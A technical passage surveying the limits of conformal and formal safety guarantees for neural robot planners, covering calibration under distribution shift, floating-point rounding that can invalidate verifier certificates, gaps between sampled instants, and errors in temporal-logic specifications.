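The zonotope proof starts at the 32 numbers, so it doesn't cover the earlier step from the camera, where the disturbance enters, to those numbers. On test situations, the training box contained the actual shift in the numbers 76% to 100% of the time, depending on the random seed. The team therefore calibrated the complete path from camera to action. They used 200 starting situations, each with one random camera shift, and scored each by the largest change in any continuous action coordinate over 16 stored states. For 99% coverage,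 the radius is the 199th smallest score.

The table shows medians over three training seeds for the task of putting a bowl in a drawer and closing it. The last column replaces each sampled change with a sound upper bound from set propagation, using a box as large as the actual shift.

| Training method | 99% radius from samples | 99% radius from propagated sets |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.191 | 937 |
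| Consistency between camera views | 0.201 | 962 |
| Adversarial training | 0.138 | 687 |
| Set-based training | 0.111 | 1.9 |

On 100 new situations, coverage was between 99% and 100%. With 200 calibration scores, the 95% confidence limit for the share of new situations that exceed the radius is about 2.4%, so the true coverage could be somewhat below the target. Set-based training made the propagated bounds about 500 times tighter, but they were still about 17 times as large as the sampled radius.

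The arm could still do this task, with success rates of 86% to 98% in a separate check. Across ten tasks, set-based training met the team's 85% success threshold on three, compared with one for the baseline, but success without a camera shift fell from 60% to 30% on one task and from 78% to 48% on another. In this broader test, which used a different training protocol and one seed, the radius on the drawer task was 0.293 with set-based training and 0.250 with the baseline.

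The radius limits how much the commands change at the stored states, but it doesn't establish whether the arm's motion satisfies a specification. A changed command may also move the arm to a state that differs from every stored one. An engineer could use the radius as a disturbance limit when computing worst-case reachable sets, but the result would hold only with the probability of the conformal guarantee.

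### When steering changes the distribution

Guidance or selection after calibration can break exchangeability. Suppose 10% of a planner's routes exceed the calibrated tracking margin, and these tend to be the fastest because they take corners sharply. If the planner draws eight routes and executes the fastest, the executed route could exceed the margin up to 57% of the time ($1-0.9^8 \approx 0.57$).

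*Calibrated for Which Policy?* (2026) measured this effect for a fixed model that predicts a robot's motion. Coverage fell from 90.2% to 81.6%, then 69.0%, then 55.0% as the distribution of actions moved away from the calibration data in three steps.

The simplest fix is to treat guidance and selection as part of the planner and calibrate the whole procedure on new runs. Any change to the procedure requires fresh data.

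Weighted conformal prediction reuses the old calibration runs, weighting each by its probability under the new planner divided by its probability under the old one. If doorway runs become three times as common, each old doorway run counts three times as much. In *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, learned weights restored coverage to between 90.6% and 91.8%. At the strongest shift, the average radius was 1.281, compared with 1.183 without a shift.

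Importance weighting fails when the new planner produces trajectories that the original planner never would. Projection, for instance, can place many trajectories exactly on the boundary of the allowed set, where the original planner has probability zero, so no finite weights can represent them. Even when weights exist, a large difference between the two planners concentrates the weight on a few runs, which makes the effective sample size small.

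#### Plans that change other people's behaviour

Recalibration becomes circular when people react to the robot. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman et al., 2025) gives the example of a car and a pedestrian. The car's plan depends on how much room the pedestrian might need, but changing the plan changes how the pedestrian walks, and therefore how much room the car must leave.

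The method updates the plan in episodes. It starts with a margin wide enough to be safe, runs the current plan several times and recalibrates the margin. Before switching to a new plan, it widens the margin by the maximum distance the change could shift the pedestrian's path. If the measured margin is 1.2 m and the new plan could move the pedestrian by up to 0.3 m, the new margin is 1.5 m.

The guarantee holds with a chosen confidence over the calibration data. A 90% safety level at 95% confidence needs at least 150 runs per episode. The guarantee also requires a known limit on how strongly people react to the car, which may be hard to establish for real pedestrians. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) instead searches for a margin at which the other agents' behaviour stops changing. Its safety target applies at that margin, not to the plans tried during the search.

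#### Replanning during a run

A robot that replans makes many predictions in one run, and a separate 90% guarantee for each prediction does not give a 90% guarantee for the whole run. *When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses the largest prediction error over all replanning times, future steps and nearby agents as a single score. If this score stays within its limit, so does every prediction error in the run.

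The method also allows traffic conditions to differ from the calibration data. A diffusion model generates synthetic prediction errors for the conditions the vehicle observes, and the method widens the margin to account for differences between synthetic and real errors. In ten simulated traffic settings, the vehicle was almost always safe and coverage met the 90% target. Calibrating on a single setting led to frequent violations when the vehicle planned only once, though replanning reduced them.

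The theorem assumes that the difference between synthetic and real errors has a known bound, and that the optimiser finds a safe plan at every step. Rahaman and colleagues leave the reactions of other agents to future work. Methods that adjust the margin after each observed error need fewer assumptions, but they control only the error rate averaged over time, so a robot may make several errors before the margin is large enough.

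#### Alarms calibrated on successful runs

A conformal threshold can also trigger an alarm while a generated plan is running. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that raises an alarm when the robot's observations look unfamiliar and its generated actions are highly uncertain. The method calibrates both thresholds on successful runs, so the theorem limits false alarms in familiar conditions but does not limit missed failures.

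With false-alarm limits set between 1% and 10%, the version the theorem covers detected 72% of failures. It also raised alarms in 16% of successful runs, exceeding those limits, probably because the tests included unfamiliar objects and starting positions. The theorem doesn't cover the version with the best overall score, which detected 91% of failures but raised alarms in 35% of successful runs.

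## What a probability-one guarantee leaves out

Restricting a planner to certified latent inputs can bring the bound on its violation rate down to zero, which tests on samples can never do. But the proof covers only a function of real numbers, run from one starting state on one map and checked against one formula at specific times. A deployed robot can differ in all of these respects.

### Rounding

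A proof about real numbers does not account for floating-point rounding. Neural networks usually run in 32-bit floating point, which keeps about seven significant digits and rounds the result of every operation. If a planner outputs positions in metres north of the equator, a typical coordinate is around five million. Neighbouring 32-bit numbers of that size are half a metre apart, so just storing a position can move it by up to 25 cm.

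Rounding can invalidate a verifier's result even when the numbers are small. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, dimmed test images until a complete verifier could only just prove that no change within a small limit would alter the label. They then took the image within that limit that was closest to getting a different label and randomly changed its pixels by tiny amounts. In 82 of 320 cases, they found an image still within the limit that the network labelled differently when run. On the same graphics processor, the guarantee failed in 32 of 64 cases with a fast convolution method and in eight of 64 with plain matrix multiplication.

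CROWN, the verifier used in certified guidance, did not certify any of the dimmed digit images, because its loose bounds left a safety margin. But Jia and Rinard deliberately built a network on which its guarantee failed. They set one neuron's bias so that its input could reach exactly zero but no higher. CROWN correctly proved that the neuron would never activate in real arithmetic, but rounding activated it. Certified guidance has a milder version of this risk, because the largest box to pass verification may have passed only narrowly.

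*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) describes an attack that defeats even a certifier with a machine-checked proof of correctness. Murray added a million to every neuron in a network's last hidden layer and subtracted the effect in the next layer. The two changes almost cancel in real arithmetic, but in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding a million to 0.3 and subtracting it again gives 0.3125. The altered network kept 98.33% accuracy on handwritten digits, and the certifier approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images. For at least 24 of the approved images, the network gave a different label to another image within the certified distance.

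Ordinary training does not produce such networks. On the unaltered models, Murray found false certificates only for changes of about two millionths or less, and none between ordinary images at the usual distances. If a planner uses moderately sized coordinates in metres, rounding probably moves its routes by micrometres. An untrusted model, or a design that subtracts large numbers from each other, is the larger danger.

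#### Verifiers that account for rounding

Murray's remedy adds a term to the certifier's test. The original test accepts an input if the winning score leads by a margin $m$ greater than $L\varepsilon$, where $L$ limits how fast the margin can change and $\varepsilon$ is the certified distance. The new test requires

$$m > L\varepsilon + E,$$

where $E$ is a sound bound on the effect of rounding at that input and at every other input within $\varepsilon$. The table shows the share of test inputs certified. For the last column, Murray also ran each network in 64-bit arithmetic before deployment to measure part of the rounding error instead of assuming the worst.

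| Task | Real arithmetic | Sound for 32-bit | Sound, with measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 95.7% | 95.5% | 95.7% |
| Fashion MNIST | 83.7% | 82.2% | 83.0% |
| Particle physics | 82.9% | 76.8% | 81.6% |
| Characters, 62 classes | 86.2% | 85.0% | 85.7% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 46.1% | 18.9% | 33.0% |

The photograph and 62-class character networks have the same architecture, so network size does not explain the large loss on photographs. Murray attributes the loss to the length of the input vector relative to the certified distance, a ratio of 207 for the photographs and 35 for the characters. Latent boxes look easier by this measure. A vector of 24 standard normal numbers has a typical length of about 5, and the ratio of that length to the distance from the centre to a corner of a box with half-width 0.05 is 20. But Murray tested only classifiers, and the theory excludes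 smooth activations such as tanh.

In these tests, ensuring soundness had no drawback with 64-bit execution, but with 16-bit execution the method certified no inputs. Running a small GAN planner in 64 bits may therefore be the easiest protection against rounding errors.

General-purpose verifiers are further from a solution. *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* (Tsao and Talbot, 2026) tested four of them on nine problems with their searches for counterexamples switched off. On a CPU, α,β-CROWN declared two violating networks safe. It had made no errors on this benchmark in the 2025 competition, where it could search for counterexamples first. Tsao and Talbot's own solver, JET, rounds every lower limit down and every upper limit up. It made no errors, but it solved two problems and ran out of time on the other seven.

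One could also verify the program that runs the network. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) tested eight software verifiers on 912 such programs. On average, the tools returned correct verdicts for 11% and incorrect ones for 3%. The study also shows that rounding can undermine a basic step in bounding a network. The activation function $x/(1+|x|)$ never decreases in real arithmetic, so its values at the two ends of an interval bound its values in between. In 32-bit arithmetic, however, raising $x$ from 15 to about 15.000003 lowers the result from 0.9375 to 0.93749994.

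Even a sound analysis may describe a different computation from the one the robot performs. The result of a floating-point sum depends on the order of addition, and *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt et al., 2025) points out that ONNX, the standard file format for verification, does not record that order. Parallel hardware can also change the order from run to run. *TAO* (2025) notes that systems can remove this variation, but that the slowdown and engineering effort are non-trivial.

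A simpler safeguard for a planner is to evaluate the formula on the finished trajectory, with a small margin, before the robot moves. This catches violations caused by rounding errors anywhere in the generator. But a plan can fail this check, so the robot needs a fallback, and the proof no longer guarantees in advance that a usable plan will be available.

Rounding can also give a probability-zero event a positive probability. A computer draws from a finite list of numbers, and each number that can come up has positive probability. The earlier planner complies for every latent input except $z=0$. A common way to draw $z$ is to convert a uniform random number that is a multiple of $2^{-53}$, which gives exactly zero when the uniform number is 0.5, about once in nine quadrillion draws. A proof that the planner complies for every input in a box rules out such exceptions, provided the sampler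 clips its rounded draws to the box.

### Between the sampled instants

Suppose a robot drives along a line at 2 m/s, and its plan lists its position every half second as 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 m. A wall fills the space from 2.4 to 2.6 m. Every listed position is at least 0.4 m from the wall, so the rule "always stay out of the wall" has a robustness of 0.4, even though the robot drives through the wall between 2 and 3 m.

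If the robot's speed is limited, checking its position at sampled instants can prove that the whole path is safe. If the robot never exceeds speed $v$ and the samples are $\Delta$ apart, it is always within $v\Delta/2$ of some listed position. Here that distance is 0.5 m, so a plan whose positions all stay more than 0.5 m from every wall is safe throughout, and the plan above fails the test. *Temporal Logic Resilience for Continuous-time Systems* (2026) proves the general result behind such margins, which is that if each predicate changes by at most $L$ times the distance the state moves, shifting a signal by up to $\delta$ changes the robustness of the whole formula by at most $L\delta$.

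Formulas with nested time windows need more care because a window can open between two samples. In *Robust sampling for MITL specifications*, Fainekos and Pappas showed how to test such formulas on continuous signals using only the samples. Their method requires that the signal's dynamics meet certain conditions and that the samples satisfy the formula robustly.

The margin can rule out useful plans. For example, a 0.5 m margin rules out every route through a corridor 0.9 m wide, because no route stays that far from both walls. Sampling every 0.1 seconds cuts the margin to 0.1 m but gives the plan five times as many time steps. In a diffusion planner, a plan with more steps needs a larger latent vector, and each added dimension reduces the probability contained in the certified boxes.

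Checking the straight line between successive positions allows a smaller margin. If two positions are a distance $d$ apart, the robot can stray from the line between them by at most

$$\tfrac12\sqrt{v^2\Delta^2 - d^2}.$$

At full speed, $d = v\Delta$ and the robot has no time to leave the line between the two positions. If the positions are only 0.6 m apart, it could move 0.4 m away from that line. The speed limit has to hold for the robot's actual motion, so the controller or the hardware must enforce it.

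Checking an "eventually" rule only at sampled instants is conservative. A plan that is at its goal at one of those instants satisfies the rule, but the check can reject a plan that reaches the goal only between samples. Uzun and Açıkmeşe (2026), in *Successive Convexification for Trajectory Optimization with Continuous-time Satisfaction of Signal Temporal Logic*, handle both "always" and "eventually" rules by adding state variables to the robot's equations of motion. For an "always" rule, the idea is to accumulate the violation over time and require the total to be zero at the end. Any violation of nonzero duration then adds to the total, even if it falls between samples.

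In practice a solver accepts a small positive total. If the total integrates squared distance inside an obstacle over time, a path that is 0.1 m inside for a hundredth of a second adds only 0.0001. The numerical integration also uses finite steps. Uzun and Açıkmeşe tested the method on a simple point mass and a simulated quadrotor, using trajectory optimisation, not a generative planner.

Their survey of related work includes planners that describe a path with Bézier curves. Such a curve never leaves the smallest convex region that contains its control points, so a finite number of checks can cover every instant. A generative planner could output control points instead of positions. If a verifier then proved that all the control points lie in a convex room, the whole curve would lie there too, with no need for a margin.

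### Other starting states and other maps

The certified boxes of Giacomarra and colleagues are valid for one starting position, because their generator takes that position as a second input. Moving the robot 10 cm gives a different function of $z$. To cover a set of starting states $S$ with one latent region $B$, the verifier has to prove

$$\rho(G(s,z)) > 0 \quad \text{for every } s \in S \text{ and every } z \in B.$$

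This is harder because each latent input now has to work from every start, which shrinks the satisfying set, and because the verifier's bounds get looser as the range of inputs widens.

Suppose the earlier two-neuron generator receives $z+s$ instead of $z$, where $s$ is the starting offset, and the output must again be at least 1.4. For $s=0$, the satisfying set is $z\ge 0.4$, and linear relaxation certifies an interval around 1 with 29.0% of the latent probability. If $s$ can be anything from −0.3 to 0.3, only $z\ge 0.7$ works for every start, which lowers the satisfying set's probability from 34.5% to 24.2%. Linear relaxation then certifies the interval from 0.7 to 1.3, with 14.5%. Interval propagation can't certify an interval of any width, because the uncertainty in $s$ already spans the entire range that the method's bounds allow.

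Verifiers already handle such sets for small networks. Cordeiro and colleagues describe a property of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks that covers every situation in which an intruder is directly ahead and approaching. To check this property, the verifier receives a range for each of the network's five measurements.

For larger networks, the usual remedy is to divide the starting states into cells and certify each one separately. A 10 by 10 m room has 400 half-metre cells. At the earlier rate of ten verifier calls for a small box, certifying one box per cell would take about five and a half days for a GAN planner and 11 months for a diffusion planner, assuming the wider input range didn't slow the verifier. Distinguishing ten headings as well would take ten times as long.

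Maps are harder to verify than positions. Suppose the generator takes a map as a grid of cells, each marked 0 for free or 1 for occupied. A verifier that allows every value between 0 and 1 must also prove compliance for half-occupied cells, which never occur, and may fail because of them. Checking the real maps one at a time is infeasible, since even a 64-cell grid has about $1.8\times10^{19}$ possible maps. Cordeiro and colleagues call this mismatch between meaningful inputs and the numbers that represent them the embedding gap.

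A certificate can remain valid after small changes to the map if the generator does not take the map as input. Suppose the verifier proves that every route from a box stays at least 0.3 m outside the forbidden zone around an obstacle. If the obstacle then shifts by less than 0.3 m, all those routes still comply. This requires the verifier to record the lower bound on robustness. Giacomarra and colleagues check only whether the formula holds, so their certificates do not include that bound.

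### Rules with nothing to sample from

Restricting a distribution to a region $B$ means dividing its density by $p(B)$, which is impossible if $p(B)=0$. $p(B)$ is zero when no output satisfies the formula, and also when some outputs do but the model produces them with probability zero.

The standard example is an exact equality, such as a rule that the route must end precisely at the point (4, 2). A planner whose endpoints have a continuous distribution satisfies this rule with probability zero. Uzun and Açıkmeşe write an equality $h=0$ in temporal logic as "$h \ge 0$ and $-h \ge 0$". Its robustness is the smaller of $h$ and $-h$, which is $-|h|$. This is never positive, so a verifier that requires positive robustness will reject every box. Even a perfect plan has a robustness of zero, and according to *Robustness Analysis for Value-Freezing Signal Temporal Logic* (2013), a value of zero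 does not show whether a formula holds.

One can try to define the conditional law by allowing a small tolerance and shrinking it to zero, but the limit depends on how the tolerance is measured. Take the earlier model that generates two independent normal numbers with standard deviations 1 and 3, and require the numbers to be equal. If the tolerance is an absolute difference, such as one centimetre, the common value has a standard deviation of 0.95 in the limit. If it is a relative difference, such as 1%, the tolerance is wider for larger values and the standard deviation is 1.34. The outputs satisfy the same equation exactly in both limits, so the equation alone does not determine a conditional law, and the user has to choose one.

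The practical remedy is to state the tolerance in the specification. Suppose a planner's endpoints scatter around the goal with a standard deviation of 0.5 m in each direction. About one route in 200 ends within 5 cm of the goal, and one in 5,000 within 1 cm. Rejection sampling therefore works, but tightening the tolerance from 5 cm to 1 cm makes it 25 times slower. The planner can also enforce the equality directly, as Diffuser does for the first state of its plans. This satisfies the rule but does not sample from a conditional distribution.

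Certified guidance returns an empty region when the formula has no solution, but also when the gradient search fails or the bounds are too loose. A verifier can sometimes prove that no input in a box complies by showing that a sound upper bound on robustness is below zero over the whole box. In 24 dimensions, a box that reaches five standard deviations in every direction leaves out about 0.0014% of the latent probability, so such a proof would show that the planner satisfies the formula at most 14 times in a million. The engineer could then change the formula or retrain the model. The proof would not show whether a different planner could succeed.

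### Errors in the formula

A proof covers the formula as written, and people make mistakes when they write formulas. In their tutorial, Tumova and colleagues give the example of a robot that must keep off an epoxy floor, and they write this requirement as $\neg\Box\,\text{epoxy}$. That formula means "the robot is not always on the epoxy", so a robot that crosses the floor and steps off satisfies it. The intended rule is $\Box\neg\,\text{epoxy}$, which means "the robot is never on the epoxy".

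The survey by Manganaris and colleagues contains a similar error. A robot must never enter a busy conference room, and the formula reads $\Box\,\text{busy} \Rightarrow \neg\,\text{inside}$. Under the usual rules of precedence, "always" applies only to "busy". The formula therefore requires only that the robot not be inside at the start if the room is busy forever. If the room is ever free, the robot may enter at any time. Parentheses around the whole implication would fix this. Both errors are small and appear in specialists' teaching examples, but a verifier given either formula would certify plans that break the intended rule.

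A correct formula can also omit a requirement. The published formula for the drone in the city task leaves out the intended height limit, so a plan to fly over every building would satisfy it.

Engineers can check the formula by testing it on trajectories already known to be acceptable or unacceptable. Testing a single route across the epoxy would expose the first error. Engineers can also write the rule in structured English or learn it from examples of good and bad behaviour, as Tumova and colleagues describe. A learned formula, though, depends on which bad behaviours the examples contain.

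Translating the formula for the verifier can introduce further errors. Cordeiro and colleagues report that the standard input language, VNN-LIB, has no formally defined meaning and that users must negate many properties by hand. A robustness rule that takes one line of mathematics becomes a couple of thousand lines for a small image classifier, and few people would spot a wrong sign among them. Two newer languages, Vehicle and CAISAR, let users write short definitions and generate the long version automatically. If a planner has the formula built in as extra network layers, one can compare those layers with an independent robustness calculation on a few thousand random trajectories.

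The last gap is between the network's output and the robot's motion. Many generators produce coordinates scaled to the range from −1 to 1, which other software converts to metres. If one unit stands for 10 m, a certified clearance of 0.1 units is 1 m. If someone later reuses the planner on a map where one unit stands for 5 m, the clearance drops to 0.5 m, but the network's certificate does not change. Cordeiro and colleagues divide the full argument into three proofs: that the network has some property, that the property still holds after conversion to physical quantities, and that the complete program is then safe. Certified guidance supplies only the first proof. For a robot, the third proof also has to cover the tracking controller, which SaGe-MP verifies, and the sensors. A wider margin can allow for error in a detected person's position, but not for a person the detector misses. If the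 rule is to stay 1 m from people and the detector can misplace a person by 30 cm, the planner has to keep 1.3 m from the detected position.
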